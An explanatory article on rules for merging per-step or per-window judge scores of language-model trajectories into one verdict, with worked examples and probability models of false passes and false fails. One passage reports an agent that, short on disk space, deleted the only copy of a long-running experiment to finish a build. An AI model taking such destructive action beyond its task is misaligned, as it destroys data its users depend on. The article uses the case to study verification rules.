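# Combining Step and Window Judgments into One Verdict: Minimum, Mean, Product and Any-Failure Rules

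## What is being combined, and the two ways a verdict can be wrong

Language models now check much of the work that other language models produce. One model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, or operates a computer through a few dozen actions, and another model, the *judge*, evaluates the record, called the *trajectory*. The judge can give the whole trajectory a single mark or mark each piece separately. A *combining rule* is a function that turns the separate marks into one score or verdict. Common rules take the lowest mark, the average, the product or the last mark, or reject the trajectory if any piece fails. A trajectory can pass under one rule and fail under another, even when the marks are the same.

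### Steps, windows and the models that score them

A *step* is a unit of the trajectory as its author produced it, such as a line of reasoning or one tool call by an agent (a language model that acts through software). *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a thought, the action that follows it and the environment's response as one step. The paper's agent runs average 28 steps on software repair and 33 on terminal tasks, and the longest reach 200. A *window* is a stretch of the trajectory that the evaluator cuts out, whatever steps it contains. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) splits proofs into chunks of at most *k* lines and reviews each chunk in a separate call. The arithmetic for combining judgments is the same for steps and windows.

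Some judges are general models given a prompt, and others are specially trained. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares two trained kinds. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution and is trained on labels for the final result, which in that paper came mostly from an automatic check of the answer. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores every step, and the paper's PRM was trained on about 800,000 step labels that people had assigned to some 75,000 solutions. The ORM's training labels have a known flaw, because a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets a good label. A PRM can identify the bad step, but its output is a list of scores, which *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines as a vector with one number between 0 and 1 for each step.

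A list of judgments is enough for debugging, but not for deciding whether to accept a proof, or which of two solutions to keep when one has a single doubtful line and the other has several slightly doubtful ones. Lightman and colleagues needed one score per solution because they wanted to compare many solutions to the same problem. An outcome reward model (ORM) already gives each solution a single score, so there is nothing to combine.

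### The rules

Let $s_1, \dots, s_T$ be the scores of the $T$ steps, each between 0 and 1, with higher meaning better. A step counts as a failure if its score is below a threshold $\theta$.

- Minimum: $\min_t s_t$
- Arithmetic mean: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$
- Product: $\prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t$
- Geometric mean: $\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)^{1/T}$
- Last step: $s_T$
- Any-failure: fail the trajectory if $s_t < \theta$ for at least one $t$
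- At least $k$ failures: fail the trajectory if $s_t < \theta$ for at least $k$ values of $t$

Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. That interpretation requires each score to estimate the correctness of its own step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that the scores of some PRMs instead estimate the chance of a correct final answer. The last-step rule uses only the final step's score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes this as using a PRM, in effect, like an ORM. The rule is nonetheless the default in scorio, a Python library for choosing among sampled solutions.

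The geometric mean is the product with the direct effect of length removed. It needs positive numbers, so *Grounding the Score* (2026), which uses it for judges that read both images and text, first shifts and rescales the step rewards to make them all positive. When a score measures a defect, the worst step has the highest score, so the maximum replaces the minimum. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) takes the minimum of the validity scores and the maximum of the redundancy scores.

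The two counting rules are older than language models. In sensor networks, a central unit receives one bit from each sensor and decides whether something is there. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the "OR" rule, under which one report is enough, as the $k = 1$ case of a general rule that requires $k$ reports out of $n$. The any-failure rule is the OR rule applied to reports that something is wrong instead of reports that something is there.

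Any-failure with a fixed step threshold is also the same rule as a threshold on the minimum. At least one score lies below $\theta$ exactly when the smallest score lies below $\theta$:

$$\exists\, t : s_t < \theta \iff \min_t s_t < \theta.$$

So a system that rejects on any flagged step and a system that accepts when the minimum score is at least 0.8 may be the same system. Similarly, "at least $k$ failures" is a threshold on the $k$-th smallest score. Lightman and colleagues used both the minimum and the any-failure rule. They compared the minimum with the product as ways of scoring solutions. When they used their large PRM to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being bad, and a solution as correct only if every step passed.

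When the judge gives only 0 or 1 for each step, the product of the verdicts equals their minimum, and both are 0 if any step fails. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines a correct solution as one in which every step is correct and writes this as a product of 0/1 verdicts.

With graded scores the rules separate, though in a fixed order. For any list of scores between 0 and 1,

$$\prod_t s_t \;\le\; \min_t s_t \;\le\; \Big(\prod_t s_t\Big)^{1/T} \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t .$$

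At a common threshold, the product therefore rejects every trajectory that the minimum rejects and possibly more, and the arithmetic mean rejects the fewest of the four. Each rule can have its own threshold, however, so comparisons at a common threshold partly reflect the choice of threshold.

### Two lists through every rule

In this example, trajectory A is short and has one bad step, with scores (0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.95), and trajectory B is long, with twelve steps each scored 0.70.

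| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.76 | 0.70 | A |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.014 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.64 | 0.70 | B |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |
| Any-failure, θ = 0.5 | fail | pass | B |
| At least 2 failures, θ = 0.5 | pass | pass | tie |
| Any-failure, θ = 0.75 | fail | fail | tie |
| At least 2 failures, θ = 0.75 | pass | fail | A |

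The minimum and the product are often grouped together as the strict rules, but they disagree here because the product depends on the number of steps. With four steps at 0.70, B would have a product of 0.24, which is higher than A's 0.17. A fifth step at 0.70 would lower B's product to 0.168 and put A ahead, even though B's steps would be no worse. Lightman and colleagues noticed this effect in their own system and called it a slight bias against solutions with more steps. The counting rules depend just as heavily on the step threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 changes all twelve of B's steps from passes to failures.

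The right ranking depends on what the scores reflect. If 0.20 marks a real error and 0.70 is this judge's usual score for routine work, B should rank higher. If each 0.70 means a 30% chance of an error, independent of the others, B almost certainly contains an error and A is more likely to be correct.

### False passes and false fails

A *false pass* is a verdict that accepts a trajectory that is in fact faulty. A *false fail* is a verdict that rejects a trajectory that is in fact sound. As rates they have different denominators:

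$$\text{false-pass rate} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{faulty}), \qquad \text{false-fail rate} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{sound}).$$

The judge's *false-alarm rate* is the chance that it marks a sound step as faulty, and its *miss rate* is the chance that it marks a faulty step as sound. A step error does not always cause a trajectory error. Under the any-failure rule, one false alarm in a sound trajectory produces a false fail, but a false pass requires the judge to miss every faulty step and raise no false alarms on the sound ones. If it misses the real error at step 3 and marks a sound step 9 as faulty, the trajectory fails, which counts as a correct rejection even though the reason is wrong. The chances of a false fail and a false pass both change as the trajectory gets longer.

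Researchers use conflicting names for these errors because they differ on whether "positive" means correct or faulty. Huang and colleagues treat a correct proof as the positive. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) does the same, so a false negative is an expert-verified proof that is rejected and a false positive is a flawed proof that is accepted. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses "contains error" as the positive class, so a false positive there is a sound proof that the system rejects.

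The conflicting terms matter here because both groups use the same benchmark, Hard2Verify (200 model-written proofs for competition problems), and both reject a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. Barkallah and colleagues note that more checks mean more false positives and fewer false negatives. Huang and colleagues report the same tradeoff in opposite terms. Their stricter checking catches many more flawed proofs but rejects a few correct ones, which in their vocabulary means fewer false positives and more false negatives. "Recall" also changes meaning, since under one convention it is the share of errors found and under the other it is the share of correct proofs accepted. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) avoids the problem by using the terms false acceptance and false rejection, and under-critical and over-critical mistakes.

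### Ranking and accepting

A combined score has two quite different uses. The first is ranking. In *best-of-N* selection a model produces $N$ solutions to one problem, and the system keeps the solution with the highest combined score $R$:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\max_{S \in \{S_1, \dots, S_N\}} R(S).$$

The other is accepting or rejecting a single trajectory by checking whether $R(S)$ reaches a threshold. Ranking needs only the right order among candidates for the same task. If a problem is hard and the judge gives every attempt a low score, the best attempt can still rank first. A threshold needs scores that mean the same thing across tasks and trajectory lengths.

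The product and the geometric mean always rank candidates of equal length the same way, because the geometric mean is the $T$-th root of the product and taking a root preserves order. But they can give different verdicts when the same threshold is applied to both. If a trajectory has twelve steps, each scored 0.90, its geometric mean is 0.90 and its product is 0.28, so at a threshold of 0.5 it passes under the geometric mean and fails under the product.

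*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in real judges. The judges had to find translations of word problems into formal logic that run normally but are not equivalent to a reference translation. The PRM, with step scores combined by the minimum, and the ORM had nearly the same AUROC, at 0.756 and 0.762. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sound item scores above a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the PRM flagged only 15.8% of the faulty translations, while the ORM flagged 58.5%. With 260 faulty translations among 950, the reported precision figures imply that the ORM also rejected about 28% of sound translations, against about 5% for the PRM.

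Switching the combining rule did change how well the PRM ranked translations, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the minimum, 0.772 for the mean and 0.803 for the last step, but all three rules still need a threshold. A cut-off other than 0.5 might have worked better for the PRM, and finding it takes labelled examples. These AUROC figures pool translations of 197 different problems, whereas best-of-N compares candidates within one problem, so the differences between rules may not carry over to best-of-N.

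A judge can also be bad at ranking candidates and still give a usable signal to stop. *RubricRefine* (2026) describes a system that revises an agent's planned tool use until a judge gives it the top score of 10. This requires only that a 10 be trustworthy, so the judge can be useful even if its middling scores are close to noise. Picking the best of several candidates would require higher scores to mean better work across the whole range.

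### When one fault spoils the whole

The minimum, the product and the any-failure rule are all based on the assumption that one faulty step makes the whole trajectory faulty. However many excellent steps a trajectory has, its minimum or product can't exceed its worst step score. Excellent steps can raise the arithmetic mean above that score, and under an "at least $k$ failures" rule, the first $k - 1$ failures don't change the verdict.

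For a proof, the assumption that one wrong step makes the whole wrong is close to a definition. Hard2Verify labels a proof correct only if every step is correct. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) keeps the minimum as its default because a single error invalidates a proof, even though the mean did slightly better in its own tests. That choice is based on what the score should mean.

Even for proofs, someone has to decide what counts as a fault. In one false fail in *AdvancedMathBench*, the judge rejected a valid stability argument because the argument used a standard approximation without restating the routine derivation. Barkallah and colleagues expect such complaints, along with typos and harmless ambiguities. They give all the flags to another model, with a description of how strict to be, rather than rejecting on any flag within a single pass. This "calibrator" gives the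 verdict, so it is also a combining rule, though one without a formula.

This assumption often fails for agents, because they can repair their mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors from agents working in browsers and desktop applications, and found that the agents themselves corrected 725 of them, about 52%. In one run, the agent typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake, and reopened the airline's site to continue. In 172 of the 725 cases, the annotators found no moment when the agent recognised the error, and it went away as the work continued.

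Rahman and colleagues give a lower figure. Of the runs that contained a mistake, 30.5% still solved the task. Their test was harder because the whole task had to succeed, not just the local error disappear. They also counted a step as an error only if it led away from any path to a solution. If "sound" means that the task got done, then with either figure, a judge that never errs on a single step would still produce false fails under the any-failure rule. It would correctly flag the mistake, and the rule would then reject a run that had recovered.

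One bad step can violate a prohibition, just as one can invalidate a proof. If an agent must not destroy data and does so once, nothing it does later changes the verdict. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. If a judge had given that deletion a 0 and each of 29 other steps 0.95, the mean would be 0.92 and the minimum would be 0.

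## Probability models: error rates as the number of judgments grows

Even if a judge is equally accurate on every step, the accuracy of its combined verdict can change with the length of the trajectory. Probability theory gives the size of this effect for each combining rule if the judge's errors are independent, meaning that an error on one step does not change the chance of an error on another. Real judges tend to repeat their errors, so the formulas are a baseline rather than a forecast. Figures without a named source are illustrations calculated from assumed error rates.

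Let $a$ be the judge's false-alarm rate, $b$ its miss rate, $T$ the number of steps and $m$ the number of faulty steps. A trajectory is sound if $m = 0$ and faulty if $m \ge 1$.

### The any-failure rule

A sound trajectory passes the any-failure rule only if the judge clears all $T$ steps. The judge clears each sound step with probability $1-a$, and under independence these probabilities multiply:

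$$\text{false-fail rate} = 1-(1-a)^T.$$

A false pass takes $m$ misses and no false alarm on the $T-m$ sound steps:

$$\text{false-pass rate} = b^m(1-a)^{T-m}.$$

Statisticians call the first formula the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among several tests. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* calculates it as 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% level. *Hypothetico‐Deductive Reasoning in Direct Oral Anticoagulant Trial Meta‐Analyses* applies the formula to published medical analyses. The median analysis included 10 tests, and the largest included 67, which gives a nominal 97% chance of at least one false positive.

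Both formulas have counterparts in medical diagnosis. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives the error rates for $n$ tests on one patient when a single positive result is enough for a positive diagnosis. The tests all look for the same disease, so each extra test is another chance to catch it. But in a trajectory with one faulty step, only one judgment can catch the fault, and the other $T-1$ can only raise false alarms.

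The table assumes a miss rate of 30% and one faulty step in each faulty trajectory.

| Steps | False fails, a = 1% | False passes, a = 1% | False fails, a = 5% | False passes, a = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 27.4% | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 18.3% | 92.3% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 11.1% | 99.4% | 0.2% |

The false-pass rate falls as trajectories get longer, even though the judge gets no better at finding faults. With 100 steps and a 1% false-alarm rate, the judge flags the faulty step in 70% of faulty trajectories, the same share as with 10 steps. In another 19%, it misses the fault but flags at least one sound step, so the rule rejects the trajectory for the wrong reason. The remaining 11% pass. With 100 steps and a 5% false-alarm rate, the false-pass rate is only 0.2% because the rule rejects nearly every trajectory, whether sound or faulty.

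### What a verdict is worth at different lengths

Dividing the chance that a faulty trajectory passes by the chance that a sound one passes gives

$$\frac{b^m(1-a)^{T-m}}{(1-a)^T} = \left(\frac{b}{1-a}\right)^m,$$

which doesn't depend on $T$. For a given number of faults, an acceptance is equally strong evidence of soundness at every length. Rejections lose their value instead. With $a$ = 1%, $b$ = 30% and one fault, a faulty 10-step trajectory is 7.6 times as likely to fail as a sound one, while a faulty 100-step trajectory is only 1.4 times as likely.

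The share of rejected trajectories that are faulty, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how common faults are. Böttcher and colleagues use the standard formula for it. If 20% of trajectories contain one fault, then 65% of the rejected 10-step trajectories are faulty, but only 26% of the rejected 100-step ones. Someone who reviews the long rejections by hand would find faults only slightly more often than in a random sample, where the rate is 20%. At both lengths, 7% of accepted trajectories are faulty.

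In practice, longer trajectories usually contain more faults. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a task as $n$ steps that must all succeed, each independently with probability $p$, so the task succeeds with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.95$, ten steps succeed only about 60% of the time. If we apply this model to the trajectories under review, with a 1% chance of a fault at each step and the same judge as before, about 10% of 10-step trajectories are faulty, and 3% of the accepted ones are. At 100 steps, 63% of trajectories are faulty, and so are 26% of the accepted ones. The false-pass rate falls from 27% to 8% over the same range, so it can fall even as the share of faulty trajectories among those accepted grows.

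### The arithmetic mean

The mean has the opposite weakness. Suppose that sound steps score $\mu$ on average, a faulty step scores $d$ less, and each score carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. One faulty step lowers the expected mean of the trajectory by $d/T$. The noise in the mean shrinks too, but only to $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The gap between sound and faulty trajectories, measured in standard deviations of the mean, is therefore

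$$\frac{d/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}.$$

Under the mean rule, a single faulty step becomes harder to detect as the number of steps grows. Suppose sound steps score 0.9 on average, a faulty step scores 0.2, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10 steps, the fault lowers the mean by 0.07, which is 2.2 times the mean's standard deviation of 0.032. With 100 steps, it lowers the mean by 0.007, which is only 0.7 times the standard deviation of 0.01. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.69. With a threshold halfway between the average scores of sound and faulty solutions, the false-fail and false-pass rates are both 13% at 10 steps and 36% at 100.

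That threshold changes with length, so a system that uses one fixed threshold for all lengths does worse. At 10 steps, a threshold of 0.85 fails about 6% of sound trajectories and passes about 26% of faulty ones. At 100 steps, the mean score averages 0.900 for sound trajectories and 0.893 for faulty ones, with noise of only 0.01, so nearly all of both pass. With a fixed threshold, the any-failure rule rejects nearly all long trajectories, while the mean accepts nearly all long trajectories that contain a single fault.

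With $m$ faults, the gap becomes $md/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$, so the number of faults must grow as the square root of the length to keep the gap constant. If faults make up a constant share of the steps, the gap grows with length, and the mean separates good trajectories from bad ones more reliably. The mean is therefore well suited to detecting work that is poor throughout, but not a single decisive error.

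### The product and the geometric mean

When every step scores 0.98, the product falls as $0.98^T$, while the geometric mean stays at 0.98. The table also shows the results when one step scores 0.20 instead.

| Steps | Product, all 0.98 | Product, one step at 0.20 | Geometric mean, all 0.98 | Geometric mean, one step at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
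| 100 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the product accepts uniformly good trajectories of up to 34 steps and rejects all longer ones. Length also affects ranking, because about 79 additional good steps lower the product as much as one bad step. For example, a 10-step trajectory with a serious fault has a product of 0.17 and ranks above a sound 100-step trajectory, which has a product of 0.13.

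Whether this drift is a mistake depends on what 0.98 means. If each step really has a 2% chance of being wrong, independent of the others, then a 100-step trajectory has a 13% chance of being entirely correct, and the product is that probability. Lightman and colleagues interpret their product this way. If 0.98 is just the score the judge gives sound steps, the product only penalises length.

The geometric mean removes the drift but brings back dilution. At a threshold of 0.9, it rejects the faulty 10-step trajectory in the table but accepts the faulty trajectories of 50 and 100 steps. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the step logarithms, while the logarithm of the geometric mean is their average. As with the arithmetic mean, one fault shifts that average by an amount proportional to $1/T$, while noise shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

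The product also dilutes the effect of a bad step, though less visibly. A bad step multiplies the product by about 0.2 at any length, which shifts its logarithm by a fixed amount, but random variation in that logarithm grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and gradually hides the shift. A threshold that falls with length would correct for the product's drift but not for the dilution, since the product and the geometric mean rank trajectories of equal length identically.

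Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, works through the same algebra by deleting a step. Removing the third step from the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9) raises the product from 0.454 to 0.648 (43%) and the geometric mean from 0.821 to 0.865 (5%). Deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the product, even if the argument needed that step. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted score was below that mean, and the minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single lowest. These results assume the other scores stay fixed. Zheng points out that a PRM may score the remaining steps differently when it reads the shortened solution, which can cancel the gain.

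Zheng also writes the two rules as members of one family, $T^{-\alpha}\sum_t \log s_t$, where $\alpha = 0$ ranks trajectories as the product does and $\alpha = 1$ as the geometric mean does. Values in between partially penalise length. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't reorder trajectories of the same length, so it can correct a length bias but can't make a single fault easier to see among them.

### The minimum

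The minimum of continuous scores also drifts downwards, because more steps give the judge's noise more chances to produce a low score. With normal noise the drift is slow. On average, the lowest of $T$ scores lies no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln T}$ below the mean of the individual scores. For sound steps at 0.9 with noise of 0.1, the expected minimum is about 0.75 for 10 steps, 0.68 for 50 and 0.65 for 100. (The normal curve allows some scores above 1, which makes no difference at the low end.)

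A faulty step scored at 0.2 is still far below those values. With a threshold of 0.5 on the minimum, a 100-step trajectory has a false-fail rate of 0.3% and a false-pass rate of 0.1%. On the same scores, the mean gave 36% for both rates, even with the best threshold for that length.

This example favors the minimum because a gap of seven standard deviations makes the judge almost perfect on single steps. The slow drift also depends on assuming normally distributed scores, which makes very low scores for sound steps extremely rare. If the judge instead scores one sound step in a hundred near zero, the minimum is near zero in 63% of sound 100-step trajectories. The any-failure rule gives the same figure at a 1% false-alarm rate because the two rules are equivalent.

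Statistical theory supports the minimum when faults are few. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares two ways of detecting whether any of $p$ noisy measurements contains a real effect. The "Max test", like the minimum rule, uses only the most extreme measurement, while analysis of variance (ANOVA) adds up the squares of all the measurements. A single effect must be at least about $p^{1/4}$ times the noise for ANOVA to detect it reliably, but only about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ times the noise for the Max test. The plain mean does worse than ANOVA because it doesn't square the deviations, so the effect must be of order $\sqrt{p}$. For 10,000 judgments, these scales are about 4 for the Max test, 10 for ANOVA and 100 for the mean.

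The advantage disappears as faults become more common. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that ANOVA is essentially optimal once there are at least about $\sqrt{p}$ effects, and that the Max test is optimal only up to about $p^{1/4}$. With 10,000 judgments, these boundaries are 100 faults and 10 faults. Between these boundaries, a method called higher criticism does better than either test. It counts the measurements beyond each possible cut-off, compares the count with what chance would produce, and uses the largest excess. These results are for very large $p$, so they indicate the trend for a trajectory of 50 steps but don't give exact boundaries.

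### Adjusting the threshold for length

One way to stop false fails from growing is to make the judge less ready to flag a step as the trajectory gets longer. Solving the false-fail formula for $a$ gives the per-step false-alarm rate that a chosen false-fail rate $F$ allows:

$$a = 1-(1-F)^{1/T}.$$

To keep the overall false-fail rate at 10%, the false-fail rate per step must be 1.05% for 10 steps, 0.21% for 50 and 0.105% for 100. Šidák introduced this correction for statistical tests in 1967. It is exact for independent tests and, as *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* notes, tends to be too strict when the tests are strongly positively correlated.

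The simpler Bonferroni correction sets $a = F/T$, which gives 1%, 0.2% and 0.1% for the same lengths. It does not require the judgments to be independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* states this bound for two medical tests. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* notes that judging a set of tests by its smallest p-value is equivalent to Bonferroni. A system that accepts trajectories by their minimum score can therefore apply the correction by lowering its threshold as $T$ grows.

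A lower threshold also misses more faults. The table shows how many in a harder example, where sound steps still average 0.9 with noise of 0.1 but the faulty step averages 0.6, a gap of three standard deviations instead of seven. For each length, the threshold for each of the two rules is set to give 10% false fails.

| Steps | Threshold on the minimum | Chance of missing the faulty step | False passes, minimum | False passes, mean |
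|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 24% | 22% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 45% | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.59 | 53% | 48% | 84% |

The minimum beats the mean at every length, but at 100 steps it still accepts almost half of the faulty trajectories. Only a judge that better separates sound from faulty steps could lower both error rates. Measuring such a judge is also hard, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.105%, a tester would need about 9,500 labelled sound steps to observe ten false alarms.

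A fixed step threshold, such as the 20% cut-off Lightman and colleagues used for labelling, makes no such adjustment. They called the figure arbitrary and chose it because their PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels.

Another method avoids both the formula and its independence assumption by setting the threshold on whole trajectories. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) defines the error rate as the chance that a sound trajectory triggers a rejection at any step. To set the threshold, the method records the worst step score in each of a sample of sound trajectories and chooses a value that only a small share of these scores would cross. The worst scores already reflect the lengths of the trajectories and any dependence between steps. With the paper's settings, guaranteeing a false-fail rate of at most 10% takes at least 49 sound trajectories, and with fewer the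 method never rejects anything.

The limit holds on average over trajectories like those in the calibration set. A single cut-off on the worst score will still reject sound trajectories more often when they are long than when they are short. A system that later handles longer tasks may therefore exceed the limit.

Sadhuka and colleagues measured the trade-off between false fails and detected failures on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a false-fail limit of 40%. Rejecting whenever the judge's raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of the unsuccessful trajectories but rejected 60% of the successful ones. The calibrated cut-off on the worst score reduced false fails to 12% but caught only 36% of the unsuccessful trajectories. Part of that drop in detection occurred because the cut-off was stricter than the 40% limit required.

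The full method caught 78% with 31% false fails. It estimates how much more likely the whole sequence of scores so far would be in an unsuccessful trajectory than in a successful one. Unlike the minimum, which uses only the worst score, this estimate can use a pattern of mildly low scores as evidence.

### Requiring several failures

If the judge gives only pass or fail for each step, there is no score threshold to move, but the system can demand at least $k$ failures before it rejects. The number of false alarms in a sound trajectory follows a binomial distribution, so

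$$\text{false-fail rate} = 1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{T}{j}a^j(1-a)^{T-j}.$$

The next table uses 100 steps, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 30%.

| Failures needed | False fails | False passes, one faulty step | False passes, three faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 48% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 79% | 33% |

Requiring two failures instead of one to reject a trajectory removes more than half of the false fails, but it more than quadruples the false passes for trajectories with a single fault. Even when the judge finds that fault, the rule rejects the trajectory only if the judge also raises at least one false alarm.

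If a judge gives graded scores, keeping the any-failure rule and lowering the step threshold catches single faults better than the two-failure rule does. Assume that the scores for sound and faulty steps follow normal curves with equal spread, so that the two error rates determine the distance between the curves. Lowering the threshold until false fails reach 26% then gives 34% false passes for one fault, against 48% for the two-failure rule. For three faults, the figures are 7% and 9%, and for five, the two-failure rule is slightly better. The two-failure rule is therefore a reasonable choice when faults come in clusters or when an isolated fault does little harm.

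A fixed $k$ also stops working as trajectories get longer. With the same 1% false-alarm rate, the two-failure rule rejects 26% of sound trajectories at 100 steps and 60% at 200, so $k$ has to rise with length. If $k$ rises in proportion to length, the rule accepts trajectories with more and more real faults, and a single fault soon has almost no effect on the verdict.

### Checking the same step again

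A judge can check each step several times and combine the results. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes several rules for combining tests on one patient, including the majority rule, which gives a positive diagnosis if more than half of the results are positive. This rule works well for repeated checks of one step, but it would be useless across the steps of a trajectory with a single fault, because most steps are sound. If the majority of three independent checks decides each step, the false-alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.03% and the miss rate from 30% to 22%. Applying the any-failure rule to these majority results gives 3% false fails and 21% false passes at 100 steps, compared with 63% and 11% for single checks. This requires 300 judge calls instead of 100.

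A version that uses fewer calls rechecks only the steps the judge flagged, and rejects the trajectory if both checks of a step find a fault. For a sound 100-step trajectory, this adds about one call on average. False fails fall to 1%, but the judge now has to catch a fault twice, so false passes rise to 50%. Böttcher and colleagues show that this kind of series testing is as accurate as running both tests on everyone and uses fewer tests.

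*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that verify citations, compared a strict and a lenient rule on the same database lookups. Flagging a citation as fabricated when any one database had no match gave a false-positive rate of 72.9%. Requiring all the databases to lack a match lowered the rate to 4.9% but caught fewer fabricated citations. Adding a check for records that contradicted the citation recovered the loss, catching 82% of fabrications at a false-positive rate of 5.1%.

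Flags can also trigger a correction instead of a rejection. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* models this case as well. Let $r$ be the chance that a correction repairs a real fault and $h$ the chance that a needless correction breaks a sound step. The reliability of each step then changes from $p$ to

$$p' = p(1-ah) + (1-p)(1-b)r.$$

Checking helps only if $(1-p)(1-b)r > pah$. Suppose the false-alarm rate $a$ is 5%, the miss rate $b$ is 30%, and the chance $r$ of repairing a detected fault is 50%. If an agent's steps are 95% reliable ($p = 0.95$) and one needless correction in ten does damage ($h = 0.1$), checking raises its success rate over ten steps from 60% to 68%. An agent whose steps are 99% reliable has fewer faults to repair and more sound work to damage. If half of its needless corrections do damage, checking lowers its success rate from 90% to 73%.

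Voting helps only when the repeated checks make different mistakes. *trajectory-judge* (2026), an evaluation of judges on agent trajectories, recommends testing this before paying for several samples, because voting cannot correct a miss that every sample shares.

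## Probability models: shared errors and what a step score estimates

The formulas in the previous section treat the judgments as independent. In practice, one model makes all the judgments on a trajectory, using the same instructions and much of the same text. If it overlooks at the start that a problem concerns only whole numbers, it may flag every step that relies on that fact. Its earlier verdicts can also influence later ones if they stay in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares judges' scores with and without details of a previous evaluation in the prompt, and concludes that prior scores compromise independence.

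*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured this clustering for one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The judge gave ten yes-or-no verdicts on each of 180 short science answers, one for each item on a checklist. Zhu had built the answers from the checklists, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.7% of them wrong. If the errors had been independent, the number of errors per answer would have had a variance of 0.47, but it was 0.72. Unequal difficulty of the checklist items explains part of the gap, since independent errors at each item's own rate would give 0.59. The average correlation between errors on two items was 0.063. In nearly all the errors, the judge accepted an item that the answer lacked, so this is better evidence about misses than about false alarms.

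### False fails when errors cluster

If a judge flags either every step of a sound trajectory or none, its false-fail rate under the any-failure rule equals its per-step false-alarm rate $a$, however long the trajectory. With $a = 1\%$ and 100 steps, the false-fail rate is 1%, compared with 63% if errors are independent. Positively related errors give rates between these two.

One way to model the middle ground is to let the false-alarm rate vary from trajectory to trajectory, with independent errors within each one. The false-fail rate is then an average over the possible rates:

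$$1-E\big[(1-a)^T\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar a)^T,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average false-alarm rate. The inequality holds because $(1-a)^T$ is a convex function of $a$.

Suppose that 90% of sound trajectories are easy for the judge, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 10% are difficult, with a rate of 9.1%. The average false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Steps | False fails, fully shared errors | False fails, mixture | False fails, independent errors |
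|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 14% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 19% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | 45% | 99% |

A sound 100-step trajectory receives one false alarm on average in all three columns. In the mixture, difficult trajectories receive about nine each and easy ones about 0.1, so long difficult trajectories almost always fail and long easy ones usually pass.

A rejection is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than independence implies. With a 30% miss rate and the same mixture of false-alarm rates in faulty trajectories, a 100-step trajectory with one fault is 4.1 times as likely to be rejected as a sound one, compared with 1.4 times under independence. But the false-pass rate rises from 11% to 24%, because false alarms on other steps less often cause a trajectory with a missed fault to be rejected.

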